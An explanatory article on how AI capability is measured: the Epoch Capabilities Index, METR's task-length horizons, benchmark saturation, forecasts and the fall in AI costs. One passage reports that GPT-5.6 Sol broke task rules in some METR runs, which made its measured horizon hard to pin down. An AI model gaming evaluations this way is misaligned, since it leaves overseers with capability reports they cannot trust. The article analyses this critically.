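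The choice of curve may not matter much for the overall picture, because most of the information comes from models in the middle of a test's range, where the logistic curve is nearly straight, and most models take several tests. It matters more when comparing two models with similar scores or estimating a small change in pace.

### From 6 points a year to 14

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists revealing changes of pace as one of the index's purposes. The *FAQ* says that a change in the slope of the trend means faster or slower progress, but that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index.

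The index has shown an acceleration in 2024 in every version so far, though its size and date have moved:

| Analysis | Slower pace | Faster pace | Ratio | Where the pace changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 0.352 units a year | 0.689 units a year | 1.95 | spring 2024 |
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | about 8 points a year | about 15 points a year | 1.9 | April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 2.3 | between non-reasoning and reasoning models |

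The earlier estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, which warns about the quality of data from before 2023.

Ho and colleagues' result was weak evidence by itself. When they tested their method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The acceleration they measured in the real data also fell just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold.

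A break in April 2024 also comes five months before the first reasoning models, which is hard to explain if reasoning models caused it. The newer analysis avoids this problem by fitting a separate line to each kind of model. The line for reasoning models starts in September 2024 at 137.3, about 4.7 points above the other line, a jump equal to almost nine months of progress at the old pace. A single line with a bend can't include a jump, so fitting one may place the bend too early.

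The slower pace is the less certain of the two. It is measured from GPT-4, whose score has a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1. A simple calculation from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 gives 5.8 points a year with the central scores, 8.6 if GPT-4 was at the bottom of its interval, and 3.9 if it was at the top. Even 8.6 is well below the faster pace of 14, so uncertainty about GPT-4's score can't explain the whole acceleration.

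### Epoch AI's cross-checks

Some evidence suggests that the index tracks something real. Ho and colleagues fitted it without using release dates or training compute, and the best scores still rose in a nearly straight line over time. When they dropped random sets of benchmarks and refitted the index 100 times, the yearly gain mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units, around a central value of 0.55. The index also predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizon better than most individual benchmarks did. However, these checks would not reveal a distortion common to all recent benchmarks, because any random selection would contain it too.

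*Frontier Lag* (2026), an outside audit of AI evaluations in academic papers, used Epoch AI's index to measure capability gaps between models. When it used the Artificial Analysis index instead, for the 55% of papers where that was possible, two of its main results kept the same direction. This supports using Epoch's index to tell which models are ahead, but is weaker support for using it to measure the size of the gaps.

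Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the change of pace more directly, on four measures: the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a new index of mathematics tests, and another built from WeirdML V2. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, ranging from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It checked how well each curve predicted the following six months, then added the next result and repeated the test.

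Progress accelerated on three of the four measures. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall, with progress two to three times as fast for reasoning models. Several steadily accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

Epoch AI also repeated the analysis with different ways of choosing and spacing the models, and its conclusions held. One method drew a line between successive records so that a burst of small releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

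WeirdML V2 was the exception, and a single straight line fitted its scores best. Models get only five attempts at each of its tasks and no outside tools, a setup that Epoch AI thinks developers haven't trained for. The benchmark also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change of pace.

The three measures that showed faster progress are concentrated in mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in both fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks where correct answers are harder to check.

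### The argument that no measure has a good y-axis

A 2026 essay raises a more basic objection. It argues that to say AI is accelerating, we need a scale on which one unit always stands for the same amount of capability, and that no existing measure provides one.

A benchmark score has to reflect the skill that the test is meant to measure, and that skill has to match what we care about. These relationships are usually close enough to preserve rankings, so a model that scores higher on a good coding test is probably better at coding. They preserve the sizes of the gaps between models only if both are almost exact. Sprint times, for instance, are on a ratio scale, and faster runners tend to be better footballers, but running twice as fast doesn't make someone twice as good at football.

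According to the essay, Elo ratings, which chess uses, have meaningful units because a fixed difference in rating always means the same odds of winning. In chess, winning is more or less the ability we care about. However, a model that beats another at coding problems 99.9% of the time has odds of winning of about 1,000 to 1 without being 1,000 times better at coding. Prediction loss is more like reaction time in people, which is easy to measure precisely and is related to intelligence, but not in proportion. The essay, like Epoch AI, compares the capabilities index to IQ, and notes that nobody can show that the step from IQ 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145. On both scales, statistical assumptions determine the size of the steps.

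The index depends on the especially strong assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same curve, only shifted or stretched. If each benchmark's curve could have its own shape, the fit would determine only the order of the models. Rising scores could then mean that models were improving faster, or that the same improvement produced a larger rise on the newer tests.

The author thinks something like this may explain part of the 2024 acceleration. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 on, focused on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. The author estimates that their slopes are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. Adding them may have tilted the index towards the skills that were improving fastest. WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, showed no acceleration, as this explanation would predict. METR's time horizon did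 accelerate, but METR also combined older, easier tasks with harder ones that seem to discriminate more sharply. The two accelerations may therefore share a flaw, in which case they don't confirm each other.

Because the formula divides by the slope, a steeper slope distorts the index only if the fit gets that slope wrong. The version of the index that the author examined included a penalty that pulled the slopes towards one another. Without the penalty, the newer benchmarks were about twice as steep as the older ones. If the true ratio is 2 and the fit used 1.5, the index overstated gains on the newer tests by a third. Steady progress of 6 points a year would then have looked like 8, which is far short of 14.

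That calculation is crude and leaves out the tilt towards particular skills, which could add more, though nobody has measured how much. A good way to find out would be to run one test with a wide range, in the same setup, on many models from before and after September 2024. WeirdML comes closest to this, but it has too few early results to settle the question.

Epoch AI's newer Bayesian method might also change the answer. Epoch announced the method on 4 November 2026, and its dashboard still showed 14 and 6 points a year the next day, but the analysis behind those figures used data from 1 September.

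The essay's objection is strongest against precise claims, such as that progress is now exactly 2.3 times as fast. Something clearly changed with reasoning models, since they solve many mathematics and coding problems that earlier models couldn't. Whether progress in general capability also sped up depends on how much of that capability those problems represent.

### Ahead in mathematics, behind in software

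A model can lead a capability index overall without leading in every domain. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra topped Epoch AI's index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone, but it scored 164 on software engineering benchmarks, behind Fable 5.1 with 167.

According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a mathematics score of 170 means that Astra did as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with an overall score of 170 would. It doesn't mean that Astra is better at mathematics than at software engineering in any absolute sense. The scores also can't show which field has improved faster, because Epoch AI scales each field's scores to match the overall index.

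On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI instead called Astra the best model for software engineering to date. The claim has some support, since Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra led Terminal-Bench v4.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks. "Software engineering" covers many tasks, so different models can lead on two reasonable sets of tests.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found this pattern across most generations of Claude models, though the gap in mathematics may be narrowing. If Epoch AI added several coding benchmarks to its index, Anthropic's models would probably rise relative to OpenAI's without any change in the models.

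*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* splits the index into four scores and compares them with human results. By summer 2026, the best models had passed every group of people on scientific knowledge and reasoning. They were only just reaching the level of skilled generalists on agentic tasks, and human experts still led on "fluid intelligence". The dates at which models pass people are uncertain because four of the ten runs converged on a different solution, which shifted the dates by months or years.

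### Worn-out tests

Benchmarks also lose their value as models improve. When Ho and colleagues wrote their paper in late 2025, the best models were still far from solving the hardest benchmarks, such as FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on a security test called ExploitBench.

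A chart of benchmark scores will flatten as they approach 100%, however fast the models improve. This plateau comes from the test's maximum score and doesn't show that AI progress has stalled. Converting scores to log-odds doesn't solve the problem, because a perfect score has infinite log-odds. Epoch AI avoids infinite values by treating any score above 99.9% as 99.9%.

Mistakes in a test can lower its ceiling. If a tenth of the official answers in Humanity's Last Exam were wrong (an invented figure), a perfect model would score about 90%. Measured against that ceiling, the rise from 8% to 74.2% would be a gain of 3.9 in log-odds instead of 3.5.

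SWE-bench Verified became unreliable for other reasons. It tests whether models can fix real problems in open-source software, and OpenAI introduced it in 2024 as a more reliable version of an existing test. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI said in February 2026 that it had lost its value. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, which can raise scores without any gain in skill. Many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores. These errors may not cancel out, so a change of a few points is now weak evidence of a change in skill.

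Epoch AI still includes SWE-bench Verified in its index. The index is fitted to 59 benchmarks, so one flawed test can do only limited damage, and removing old tests would make it harder to link old models to new ones. But the index can give a test too much weight. Ho and colleagues pointed out that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would roughly double its influence. The current list has four entries for FrontierMath, covering old and new versions of its two parts.

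Ho and colleagues also checked whether developers had tuned their models for well-known tests. They compared models' scores on benchmarks whose results AI companies had published with scores on benchmarks the companies had ignored. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to between two and three months of progress, but a difference that size could easily have arisen by chance.

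New tests have to replace the old ones quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warned that progress was outpacing the evaluations meant to measure it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported 22 additions to its benchmark collection in two months, and seven of the latest went into the capability index. A trend over several years therefore combines results from very different tests, and its slope depends partly on how well the statistical method links them.

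In November 2026, Epoch AI also gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its index. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

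## The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR's time-horizon graph rates AI models by the time a skilled person would need for the tasks that the models can complete. Time is a familiar unit, unlike the arbitrary points of a capability index. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, March 2025) introduced the graph and reported that this time horizon was doubling about every seven months. Many people have retold this as AI ability doubling every seven months.

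METR was more careful, writing that capabilities were increasing very rapidly "in some sense" but that the effect on the real world was unclear. Models at the time couldn't reliably do even fairly simple computer work, such as a remote assistant's.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR chose to measure task length because AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with single steps. Most of its tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can grade the answers.

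METR pays skilled contractors to do the tasks as fast as they can, and typically about four people attempt each one. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks with no usable measurement, METR relies on an expert's estimate. These make up 29% of the 228 tasks in the 2026 version, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

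METR then runs each AI model on the tasks, six times per task, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the human time in minutes, and α and β are constants for that model. Each time a task gets twice as long, the log-odds of success fall by β. The curve crosses 50% where the log-odds are zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

When GPT-5 came out, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quoted METR's figures for the model: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points determine the whole logistic curve. The log-odds of 80% are 1.39, and 25 minutes is 2.45 halvings below 137 minutes, so the slope β is about 0.57 per halving.

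| Human time for the task | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

Only the 25-minute and 137-minute rows are METR's. The first row extends the curve much further than the data allow. METR says it would need many more tasks to measure a 99% horizon, and one of its researchers estimated that it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of lengths, with almost no errors in them. The table still shows how much the headline horizon depends on the 50% standard. At 80% reliability, the horizon is less than a fifth as long.

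### Common misreadings

The hours in a two-hour horizon measure how hard a task is, not how long a model can run by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that hosts the graph, says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent could also run all night on a task and fail.

The horizon also doesn't apply to all kinds of work. In a January 2026 METR note, Thomas Kwa, one of the graph's main authors, wrote that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. At that ratio, a model with a five-hour software horizon would have a horizon of 3 to 7.5 minutes for using a computer by sight. Kwa put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two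 minutes.

Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions and need no knowledge of a company's existing code, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argued that METR should have led with its messier tasks, since those are closer to real work. In the original data, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Those models are now old, and a lower success rate doesn't by itself show whether progress on messy tasks is slower.

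A model can fail at tasks shorter than its horizon, and the third misreading is to assume it can be trusted with all of them. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who doesn't know which kind of task they have needs to check the answer before relying on it.

Public accounts have made all of these mistakes and a broader one. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said METR had found that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. The website Aigazine wrote of a "doubling time for capability". Poleg's *The Task Horizon* correctly described a chart of 50% horizons, but then said it showed the length of work that AI "can complete reliably".

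Soon after the graph appeared, Marcus complained in *The latest AI scaling graph* that social media posts had stretched a result about software to tasks in general, a claim METR hadn't made. METR's staff have made similar complaints. One of them, Sydney Von Arx, said in an interview quoted by the journalist Derek Thompson that people were "reading too much into the graph".

### How the doubling time depends on the data

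The seven-month figure was a long-run average, and shorter periods gave faster rates. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. These equal growth factors of 3.3×, 3.9× and 6.5× per year. He described the 2025 pace as perhaps 50% faster than the historical one. That is right for the number of doublings per year, but the yearly growth factor had almost doubled.

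The estimated growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR needed longer ones as models improved. In January 2026 it switched to a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. For the same models, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the yearly growth factor from 4.6× to 6.9×. Over three years, the first rate gives about 100× growth and the second about 330×.

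The results for the newest models are especially sensitive, because few tasks are long enough to be hard for them. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, the model broke the rules in some of its runs. METR's estimate depended on how it counted them:

| Treatment of rule-breaking runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
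| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that is 20 months of progress. METR didn't consider any of the three measurements robust. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing models.

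Since May 2026, the graph has carried a warning from METR that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this set of tasks. METR added the warning along with a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Anyone who has since quoted a figure such as 30 or 70 hours from that version of the graph has used a measurement that METR had already called unreliable.

### The November 2026 update

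METR replaced its ageing tasks on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published results from a new suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new suite adds tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended work. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that the best models can complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing 10× a year.

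Models did worse where the work required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks, which METR chose for their relevance to automating AI research. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

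Models improved even at designing tests. A year earlier METR had rated models "clearly below the bar" at this, and it rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". This seems slightly inconsistent with the finding that none of the designs was useful, but a design can presumably meet a minimum standard without being worth using.

One possible reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning suits work that a computer can check and is harder to use for problems like choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. OpenAI reported the same week that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite. People disagree about how to interpret this, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

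So the 3.6-month doubling time is for one kind of work. It would be wrong to apply it to research judgment, for which METR has ratings but no time horizon that doubles.

Even the comparison with the old rate went astray. Both Faisal and Newsroom America wrote that the original graph showed a doubling every four months, when the 2025 figure was about seven. They may have been thinking of later versions of the graph. With four months as the starting point, the pace seems to have barely changed, but the yearly factor has in fact gone from about 3× to 10×:

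| Estimate | Period and tasks | Doubling time | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | long-run trend, original tasks | about 7 months | 3.3× |
| ryan_greenblatt, August 2025 | 2025 only, original tasks | 135 days | 6.5× |
| METR, before January 2026 | since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6× |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2023, larger suite | 131 days | 6.9× |
| METR, November 2026 | recent models, longest suite | 3.6 months | 10× |

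The table doesn't show how much of the rise is real. Later estimates give more weight to recent models, which supports the idea that progress sped up, but they also use different tasks. Separating these effects requires scoring the old models on the new tasks and fitting the trend over the same period with each set of tasks, as METR's January comparison did.

### Uncertain lengths and a steadier trend

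METR's individual estimates are very uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He thought it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

The doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves because it depends on their ratios. If METR's contractors were all twice as slow as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the ratio between any two models' horizons would stay the same.

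METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, even when few people attempted it or nobody succeeded. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for failed human attempts made them 28% to 47% longer, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

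If someone uses the graph to predict when AI will reach a given task length, an error of that size would move the predicted date by about five months. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about 157 days at 131 days per doubling.

Some errors could also change the doubling time. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best contractors, the times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and the newest models' horizons are too low. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR. Kwa mentions a similar worry from his colleague Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times. If METR misjudged their length, it could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. The robustness check is good evidence against random error in the human times, but it can't rule out an error that grows with task length.

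### Why 3 to 30 minutes was an easy step

METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced log₂(t) in METR's equation with a flexible curve, f(log₂ t), fitted to the data. This curve can be read as a conversion from human time to difficulty for AI.

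The conversion is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. On average, tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A model therefore needs only a small improvement to get from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one. Getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much bigger improvement, even though it is also a tenfold increase and looks identical on METR's chart.

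Suppose, using invented numbers, that difficulty rises by 1 point per doubling of the time a task takes humans in most of the range, but by only 0.1 points per doubling between 3 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours are both tenfold increases, or 3.3 doublings, but the first requires 0.33 points of ability and the second requires 3.3. If ability grew steadily, the second increase would take ten times as long as the first.

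Nguyen and Fithian checked their curves on tasks they had left out of the fit. Their predictions were better than METR's on all 12 measures, though much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AI models the curves nearly coincide, so the flat stretch has little bearing on the latest results. They also didn't dispute the exponential growth, which their statistical models produce without using release dates.

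They estimated each AI model's ability directly from which tasks it solved, without converting the result into time. After rescaling, these ability scores matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly, and better than their own corrected horizons did. METR's graph may therefore be closer to a chart of ability on its set of tasks, labelled in minutes, than to a chart of task length.

The relationship between task length and difficulty could change again for tasks longer than those in this dataset, which take humans up to about 30 hours. If week-long tasks are barely harder than day-long ones, horizons will rise sharply without much improvement in the models. If difficulty instead rises steeply with task length, progress would seem to stall.

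### Horizons without written reasoning

Most leading models write out their reasoning, which is called a chain of thought (CoT). Some researchers measure time horizons without CoT, partly because people can't monitor reasoning that a model doesn't write down. These horizons are in the same unit as those on METR's graph but are far shorter.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50% horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. The estimate for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, was 3 minutes. A 40-hour working week is about 80 times as long as half an hour, so a headline could give Astra either horizon and be off by a factor of 80 for someone who had the other one in mind. (The two figures also come from different tasks, so the ratio isn't a clean measure of what written reasoning adds.)

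The estimate is rough because Astra got nearly everything right on many of the tests. A curve fitted to the real results for short-answer tasks gave 2.5 hours. The researchers thought this was too high, so they added ten imaginary tests with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them. The estimate fell to 19 minutes. With only one imaginary test, it would have been more than an hour. When a commenter asked for evidence for the assumption, the researchers conceded that the method wasn't very principled. The assumption is a reasonable guess, but much of the estimate depends on it.

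Their earlier forecast had already proved too slow. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted a horizon above 7 minutes by 2028 and about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra probably reached 30 minutes, or came close, in September 2026.

### From task length to ability

METR's results for two successive Anthropic models show why twice the horizon does not mean twice the ability, even though horizons are measured in minutes, which are on a ratio scale.

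METR's later estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 293 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months afterwards, had a horizon of 719 minutes. If ability rose in proportion to the horizon, the 426 minutes added by this one update would represent almost one and a half times as much progress as AI had made in total up to November 2025. Opus 4.6 was a clear improvement, but nobody believes it was that large.

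On a logarithmic scale, the step from 293 to 719 minutes is much smaller, at 1.3 doublings. Kwa says GPT-2's horizon might be anywhere from half a second to 3 seconds, so reaching 293 minutes from there took between 12 and 15 doublings. The update then adds about a tenth of the progress since 2019. This sounds more sensible, but it doesn't prove that doublings are equal steps in ability. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch is evidence that some of them aren't, and the horizon, like any other measure of AI capability, can't be checked against an independent scale of ability.

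A good reply is that we may not need a scale of ability at all, because employers pay for labour by the hour. If a contractor charges $100 an hour, a four-hour task is worth $400 and an eight-hour task is worth $800, regardless of how much intelligence each requires. Time is then a meaningful unit because it is tied to money, and doubling the horizon means that AI can do individual jobs worth twice as much.

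This is the best case for METR's choice of unit, and it works for a single task that an AI model has completed correctly. It works less well for the value of the model as a worker. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on four-hour tasks, and a person checks each result and redoes the failures. If checking takes half an hour, the average human time per task falls from 4 hours to 2.5:

0.5 + (0.5 × 4) = 2.5 hours

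If checking takes two hours, the average is still four hours, so the model saves no time and adds the cost of running it. Both models in this example have a four-hour horizon.

The value of a longer horizon also depends on how much work there is at each task length. A company whose tasks nearly all take less than a day gains little when the horizon goes from 40 hours to 80. Kwa argues that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. Even if an AI model needs half as many human interventions, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated, and each will take more human work to fix.

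Prices provide one direct test of the reply, and the result counted against it. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark uses freelance software jobs with real prices, which should roughly reflect the hours each job requires. According to Kwa, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, and he still didn't know why. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues in which human time poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Hours may measure what work costs but not how hard it is for AI, in which case a time horizon for that work wouldn't mean much.

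### Extrapolations in *AI 2027*

People extend the graph's line because it is so regular. METR itself did this when it predicted that AI would reach a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, in 2030. If Astra's horizon was 40 hours in September 2026, two more doublings would bring it to about one month. That would take until spring 2027 at the recent rate, or until late 2027 at the original rate of one doubling every seven months. METR's predicted date now looks too late, though the 40-hour figure comes from a different set of tasks.

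*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, used a faster-than-exponential curve, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. By the reading of a commenter in tdo's thread, the curve put the horizon at 80% success at about 4 hours by the end of 2025. In August, GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes. To reach 4 hours by the end of December, horizons would have had to double every 45 days, three times as fast as they were doubling that year. The commenter took this as strong evidence against the curve.

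It was good evidence against that particular curve, but weaker evidence against the idea behind it. An AI system that could do anything a person can do would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. Steady exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if AI does eventually match people at everything, growth in the horizon must speed up at some point.

The difficulty is that small assumptions about the speed-up have huge effects. If the first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the doubling times add up to

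6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … = 6 / 0.1 = 60 months,

and the horizon becomes infinite after five years. If each doubling takes 5% less time, it takes ten years. A few years of noisy data can't distinguish 5% from 10%. Kwa reports that in a later model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, the equivalent setting can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

In November 2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such extrapolations with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on how well their models handled their employees' work. At 80% success, the original *AI 2027* scenario gave horizons more than 110 times as long as either company's. METR horizons estimated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

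Naam concluded that the famous charts are wrong about both current ability and its growth. The claim about current ability is persuasive if anyone uses METR's horizon to describe everyday work at an AI company. But METR had warned against this use, and part of the gap comes from comparing tidy tasks with messy ones. If the gap between tidy and messy tasks were constant, it wouldn't affect the growth rate.

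Naam also argues that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. That would be a problem for the forecasts, but it covers only a few months, and the size of the gap depends heavily on which models are compared. The ratio for OpenAI was 33 when he compared matching models, but 133 when he compared the companies' figures with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. The higher ratio puts OpenAI's in-house horizon at only about 12 minutes.

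### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, made the opposite error. In January 2026 she forecast how long the longest 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. The record at the time was about five hours, set by Opus 4.5. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised her median to 24 because progress might have sped up. She put the 20th percentile at 15 hours and the 80th at 40.

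Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) didn't take the number literally, because the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She was more impressed that Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. In March she guessed that AI's time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

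Her median of 24 hours was a reasonable reading of the evidence she had, and it still depended almost entirely on the doubling time. Starting from 5 hours in late November 2025, the published rates give very different answers 13 months later:

| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months (METR, March 2025) | 18 hours |
| 165 days (since 2023, original tasks) | 26 hours |
| 131 days (since 2023, larger suite) | 41 hours |
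| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 61 hours |

METR changed its tasks in January, and that change alone moved the answer from about the median of her forecast to its 80th percentile. For her revised guess of 100 hours to be right, the length of tasks that AI can complete had to double every three months.

By November, the reported horizon for models such as GPT-6 Astra was about a working week. That is near the top of the range Cotra forecast in January and well below her revised guess in March, although the year wasn't over and METR was using a new task suite by then. Her original forecast was too low, but she may have overcorrected.

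Cotra also doubted that the concept would still be meaningful at these lengths. Several people can't usefully share the work of debugging one failing test. A project that takes a month is easier to divide, and one that takes years nearly always consists of smaller jobs for different people. METR already says that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

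If most long software projects are bundles of shorter tasks, agents that can handle 80 hours of work might keep a project of any size going, with some agents managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a large project benefit from understanding all of it, and dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring long tasks by how many days a large team would need instead of how many hours one person would. A graph in that unit would have yet another doubling time.

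## The tenfold yearly fall in the cost of AI

A time horizon measures the length of the tasks an AI model can complete, not what the work costs. The best-known claim about cost comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations* that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about 10× every 12 months. As evidence, he cited a drop of about 150× in the price per token between GPT-4, in early 2023, and GPT-4o, in mid-2024. He contrasted this with Moore's law, which he took to be a doubling every 18 months, or about 1.6× a year.

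Altman restated the claim in July 2025, saying that OpenAI had driven down "the cost of each unit of intelligence" (Fortune, 2025). Intelligence has no agreed unit, so we can't test this version. We can test the first version by choosing a test score and tracking the price of the cheapest model that reaches it.

### Where the 150× comes from

When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens (the text a user sends) and $60 per million output tokens (the text the model writes). OpenAI's *Pricing* lists the first version of GPT-4o at $5 and $15, and a later one at $2.50 and $10. These prices are 4× to 12× lower than GPT-4's. Even compared with the long-context version of GPT-4, which cost twice as much, the largest fall is 24×.

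Altman's 150× presumably refers to a different, smaller model, GPT-4o mini. In July 2024, OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) announced the model at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, which is 200× cheaper than GPT-4 for input and 100× cheaper for output. For a customer whose tokens are 80% input, the average price per million tokens falls from $36 to $0.24, or exactly 150×.

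The average prices below assume three input tokens for every output token, the mix behind Epoch AI's price data.

| Model | Released | Average price per million tokens | Fall since GPT-4 | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 | none | none |
| GPT-4o, first version | May 2024 | $7.50 | 5× | 4× |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | $0.26 | 143× | 40× |
| GPT-4o, later version | August 2024 | $4.38 | 8.6× | 4.6× |

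None of the yearly rates is close to 10×. At 10× a year, the price would have fallen about 22× in the 16 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini. The fall Altman cites as an example of that rate is almost seven times as large.

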